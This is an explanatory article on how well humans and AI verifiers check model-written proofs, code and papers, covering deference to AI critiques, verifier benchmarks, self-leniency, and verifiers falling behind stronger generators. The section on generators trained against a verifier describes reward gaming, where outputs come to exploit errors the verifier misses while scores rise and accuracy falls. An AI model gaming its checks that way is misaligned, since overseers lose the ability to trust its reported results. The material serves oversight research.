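In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges graded mathematical proofs written by language models. Partway through the project, they began to receive summaries of possible issues from OpenAI's o4-mini. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, but the study did not measure this against a group without summaries. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini before and after the summaries were introduced. But agreement can rise either because judges find more real errors or because they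 defer to the model.

How a reasoning chain is displayed may also matter. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for errors in chains shown in different formats. For most types of error, they were somewhat more accurate with interactive formats than with ordinary text, but the difference was not statistically clear for any single type.

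*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without an automated review to start from. Developers who started from an automated review adopted 89% of the issues it raised, but they also concentrated on the places it flagged, so they could overlook problems elsewhere. The automated reviews saved no time overall, because developers had to check whether the comments were right.

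Critiques narrow evaluators' attention, which matters most when the model misses an error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. A reader who only follows up the systems' comments would probably miss these too.

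The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right, since the original papers had flaws of their own. To find out, a person would have to read about 50 comments per paper.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also explained the bug and proposed a fix. The explanations therefore hardly improved the verdicts. Their value would have to come from helping the developer, and other models judged that the explanations identified the real bug in nearly every correct rejection.

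False alarms could still cancel this benefit. With explanations and fixes, the models rejected 16.0% of correct programs. If 10 out of 100 programs have bugs, the models will correctly reject about 10 and wrongly reject about 14, so more than half of the explanations will describe a bug that doesn't exist. The study leaves it to a future timed experiment to test whether explanations save more time than false alarms waste.

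### Reviewers in daily use

OpenAI has put this trade-off at the centre of its own code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

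Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 50% likely to be correct saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 20%, the average is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should leave the comment out.

False alarms matter less when a verifier is used for training than when it helps developers, because no person has to read its objections during training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both purposes risks failing at both, and they treat training a reviewer for developers as a separate task. This suggests that the best verifier for improving a model may not be the best one for helping people.

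The reviewer checks every proposed code change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external changes a day. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

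These figures show that developers take the comments seriously, but they don't measure whether the comments are right. Developers often used Codex to revise their code, and accepting a doubtful comment may be quicker than disputing it. The reviewer and the code writer also use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same errors. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in code written by Codex and in code written by people.

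They call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. This mistake is especially tempting when the reviewer is tuned to avoid false alarms, since it leaves out problems it is unsure of. They report that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, which is a better sign than positive reactions to the reviewer's comments, but they give no figures.

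*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at another company, the Swedish software firm WirelessCar, where developers had similar worries about false alarms and whether they could trust the model. They generally preferred getting the model's review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

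*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which each of 22,977 papers received an AI-written review. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The survey measured the opinions of people who chose to respond, so it can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

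Reviewers who read the same critique might also judge less independently. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but if a shared critique does make reviewers' opinions more similar, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

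### What a better test needs

Tests of oversight usually measure whether people reach the right verdict, which can hide a serious failure when they reach it for a wrong reason. Suppose a critique falsely claims that 6 × 12 is not 72, and a reader rejects the baker's solution for that reason. Rejecting it is the right verdict, so the result is scored as a success even though the critique misled the reader about the only correct step.

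To test how critiques affect human evaluators, researchers need solutions with errors that experts have already located. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each includes both correct and flawed solutions, so researchers can measure false rejections as well as false acceptances. They can also ask evaluators what is wrong with a solution and compare the answers with the experts' notes.

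One of the datasets suits step verifiers particularly well. It has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct step-by-step solution and a deceptive one. Experts revised most of the deceptive solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and recorded the first wrong step. Researchers could test non-experts on these solutions with and without critiques, and measure how long they take.

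Even experts have trouble establishing the correct answers for such tests. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked two clinicians to answer each of 319 difficult medical questions, and marked 97 as unreliable because neither clinician gave the answer in the official key.

Researchers could also use the programming dataset to test whether people notice a bad reason for a right verdict. GPT-4 wrote arguments that each program was correct or contained a bug, and programmers looked for mistakes in the arguments. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that supported the right verdict. If readers accept the flawed arguments as easily as sound ones, they are probably judging the conclusion without checking the reasons.

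## Checking solutions from a stronger model

People most need help judging a model's work when they couldn't have done it themselves. The verifier may also be weaker than the generator then, and its ProcessBench score is a poor guide to how well it checks a stronger model's solutions. The benchmark's solutions came from 2024 open models, so a recent verifier that scores well on it is mostly checking the work of weaker models.

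### Olympiad solutions with every step marked

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, wrote the solutions. Annotators, most of them with advanced training in mathematics, marked all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with the official solutions for reference. This took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step. About 79% of the solutions are to open-ended questions, so a verifier can't judge those just by recognizing the right final answer.

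The strict marking scheme counts a step as wrong if it lacks a proper justification or depends on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right.

The table gives F1 scores, calculated as on ProcessBench, for three tasks. A verifier rejects a whole solution if it rejects any step.

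| Verifier | Marking each step | Judging the whole solution | Naming the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scalar step scorer) | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The scalar scorer reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B reached 58.0. Scores for judging whole solutions are much higher than scores for finding the first error, partly because a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it flags the wrong step.

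Weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 56% of the wrong steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 22%.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single value and then treated them as identical. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step. But polynomials can be equal at one value and differ at others. For example, x² and 2x are both 4 at x = 2, but they are 9 and 6 at x = 3. A reader could confirm this gap quickly if they knew to look for it, but a critique that approves the step gives them no reason to check.

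Longer checks helped gpt-oss-120B, whose score for marking steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting also did little in the VerifySteer experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators grade their own solutions. The share of steps a model graded correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly, which they take as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as generators. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that approves every step grades as many steps correctly as the generator got right. To do better, it only has to reject slightly more incorrect steps than correct ones.

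More recently, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested current models on whole solutions. The average of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones was 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on the same measure in 2025, but with different instructions, so the newer models aren't necessarily worse. The newer models are also much stronger than the ones that wrote the solutions. Hard2Verify is therefore becoming, like ProcessBench, a test of strong models checking weaker ones. Testing weaker models on the work of stronger ones again would require new solutions and hundreds more hours of marking.

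### Lenient towards relatives and stronger models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared how well models checked their own solutions, solutions by other models in the same family, and solutions by unrelated models. They measured the benefit as verifier gain, the amount by which accuracy rises if a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts:

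gain = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F) − a

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 83% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, that share is only 67%.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The strongest reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions in a separate step.

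Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Counting phrases is a crude test, but the explanation makes sense. If a model corrects the errors it recognizes while solving, most of the remaining errors are ones it doesn't recognize, and it will probably miss them again when it checks the solution.

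Among unrelated models too, the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong solutions it accepted. This is a correlation, but it supports the advice to choose a verifier that solves problems differently from the solver.

A separate problem is that verifiers catch a smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions and measured how often they rejected wrong ones. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, which may account for some of that drop. But nearly all the verifiers became worse at catching errors as the generators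 improved.

Generators make different kinds of errors as they improve. A weak generator solving the baker's problem might write that 28 rolls remain and then divide 32 by 4, which contradicts the previous line. A strong one is more likely to misread the problem at the start and then reason consistently, so the verifier finds no contradiction in the solution and has to reread the problem to find the error.

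With strong generators, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved results barely more than using the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Verifiers also rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, because they often worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong. In 39.1% of these false rejections, the critique contained a complete worked solution with a wrong answer, which the verifier used as evidence against the correct one.

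When a model misses errors in its own solutions, it can be difficult to tell whether it is being lenient or the errors are hard to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own Hard2Verify solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. Gemini's preference for its own solutions is clearer on correct steps, where it accepted 92.9% of its own and 85.1% of GPT-5's.

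### Verifiers go out of date

A verifier trained on solutions from one generation of models may soon have to check solutions from the next. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on solutions by older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and tested the judges on solutions by newer models, which solved 42–50%. Each judge saw one correct and one wrong solution by the same generator and had to pick the correct one regardless of their order.

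Judges trained on older solutions were less accurate on newer ones, for all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining on newer solutions raised accuracy every time, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges usually did better on the newer solutions than on the older ones, so the original drop wasn't simply due to the newer solutions being harder to judge. The judges had evidently learned something about the errors or the writing of particular generators.

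Judges trained on newer solutions were nearly as good at judging older ones as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better. For two of the three base models, training an old judge further on newer solutions worked almost as well as training a new one. But the judges were less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, so they need to be trained on new problems as well as new solutions.

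### When the generator trains against the verifier

Newer generators are not designed to get past a particular verifier, but when the verifier's score is the reward, training favours whatever the verifier accepts, including the errors it misses.

Suppose a generator makes 100 attempts at hard problems. Ten are correct, 80 contain errors the verifier catches, and ten contain errors it misses. The verifier accepts 20 solutions, half of them correct. If training rewards all 20 equally, the generator may end up writing only solutions that the verifier accepts, with half of them still wrong.

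True accuracy in this example has risen from 10% to 50%, so training the generator was worthwhile. But the verifier, which used to catch 89% of flawed solutions, now catches none, although the verifier itself hasn't changed. Testing the verifier before the generator is trained would therefore give a badly misleading picture of how it performs afterwards. The outcome is worse on problems the generator can't solve at all, because the only solutions that earn a reward are those with errors the verifier misses.

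Rahman et al. and Arunkumar et al. both measured this gap and found that scores rose while accuracy or faithfulness fell, so anyone watching only the scores would have thought training was going well.

The usual response is to keep retraining the verifier on the generator's latest solutions. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this continuously by training one model both to write solutions and to compare pairs of them. When the model chose among several of its own attempts, its results were 7–9% better than when it was trained only to solve problems or trained to score solutions one at a time. Its first attempts at programming problems also improved by up to 8.7%.

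Comparing pairs of solutions is a good way to choose one, but it is less useful for oversight because the better of the two may still be wrong. The training also relies on problems where a program can check the result.

Retraining works only if the new labels come from a source that can detect the errors the old verifier missed. If the old verifier labels the new solutions, the new verifier will learn to miss the same errors, which is also the main risk in DeepSeek's automatic labelling. Known answers help with labelling only for exercises, since open problems don't have them. Experts can supply labels for a while, but Hard2Verify's annotators needed at least 16 minutes per step even with an official solution to consult.

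### Saving experts for the solutions worth reading

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) leave the final decision to experts and use a verifier to reduce the number of solutions the experts have to read. Valid solutions to research problems are rare, so losing one matters a lot. The verifier must reject at most a small share of valid solutions, such as 5%, and within that limit reject as many invalid ones as possible.

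The average number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through is:

reviews = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, d is the share of invalid solutions the verifier rejects, and f is the share of valid solutions it rejects.

The OSVerify method separates finding errors from checking them. One part repeatedly splits the solution into smaller pieces and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each piece. A validator then judges whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The most convincing error determines the solution's score, and the method rejects the solution if that score passes a threshold.

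The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120B. Nie and colleagues chose this relatively weak model to simulate problems beyond the verifier's ability.

| Solutions | Vote among repeated checks | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university contest) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
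| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 2% of the solutions are valid, then at the Putnam100 rates an expert reads about 33 solutions for each valid one after filtering by voting, 16 after OSVerify, and 6 after OSVerify with the trained validator. The reduction in reading is smaller for research-level problems, where even the best version accepts more than a third of the invalid solutions.

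These results are also relevant to DeepSeek's assumption that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. On the research-level problems, gpt-oss-120B had a 68% chance of scoring a randomly chosen valid solution above an invalid one. When it judged reported errors instead, it had a 90% chance of telling a serious error from a harmless or invented one. The comparison is imperfect because many invented errors may be easy to dismiss.

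The validator also has to be very accurate, since wrongly confirming one invented error is enough to reject a valid solution. If it wrongly confirms 2% of invented errors and has 30 to check, it will reject a valid solution about 45% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. The better rejection rates in the table are therefore stronger evidence for the method than its accuracy on single errors.

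The 5% limit is another weak point. The rates in the table come from thresholds that meet the limit on the test solutions themselves. In a new field, researchers would have to estimate the threshold from solutions known to be valid, and with only 20 of those, one false rejection is 5%.

Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined. It also served as the verifier for a system that solves mathematics problems, and helped settle three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory with other parts of mathematics. Experts confirmed those proofs. The method still depends on experts who can recognize a valid proof.

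### Formal proof as an outside standard

A program can check a formal proof without an expert's help, because the proof's author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that translating an ordinary proof into this form takes expert-level effort.

Lean tests every step against fixed logical rules, so a stronger model can't get an invalid step accepted by writing it more fluently. Unless the checker has a bug, training a generator against Lean also can't teach it to pass off an invalid formal proof as valid.

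People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 72 − 80 = 0. A careless formal version of the baker's problem could let someone prove that a baker who makes 72 rolls and promises 80 has met every order exactly. But reading the statement of a theorem is far less work than reading its proof.

People can trust Lean's verdict without understanding the proof, but Lean doesn't provide a critique that explains the mathematics. A generative verifier offers almost the reverse. Lean's rejections are also less informative than its approvals. The LeanPRM audit by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check steps that had failed for what looked like formal reasons. The model classified 77–93% of them as mathematically sound, depending on the type of failure.

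Formal checking works where people can state the premises and the goal exactly, as in mathematical proofs, calculations, and many questions about whether a program meets a written specification. Most other reasoning can be only partly checked this way. In a medical trial, a program can check that the reported average follows from the data, but not that the researchers chose suitable patients or measured the right outcome. It also can't check whether a legal argument is fair or whether a summary leaves out something important, because people don't agree on exact rules for either.

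Generative verifiers can at least attempt these questions, but they seem weaker there too. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that need factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.
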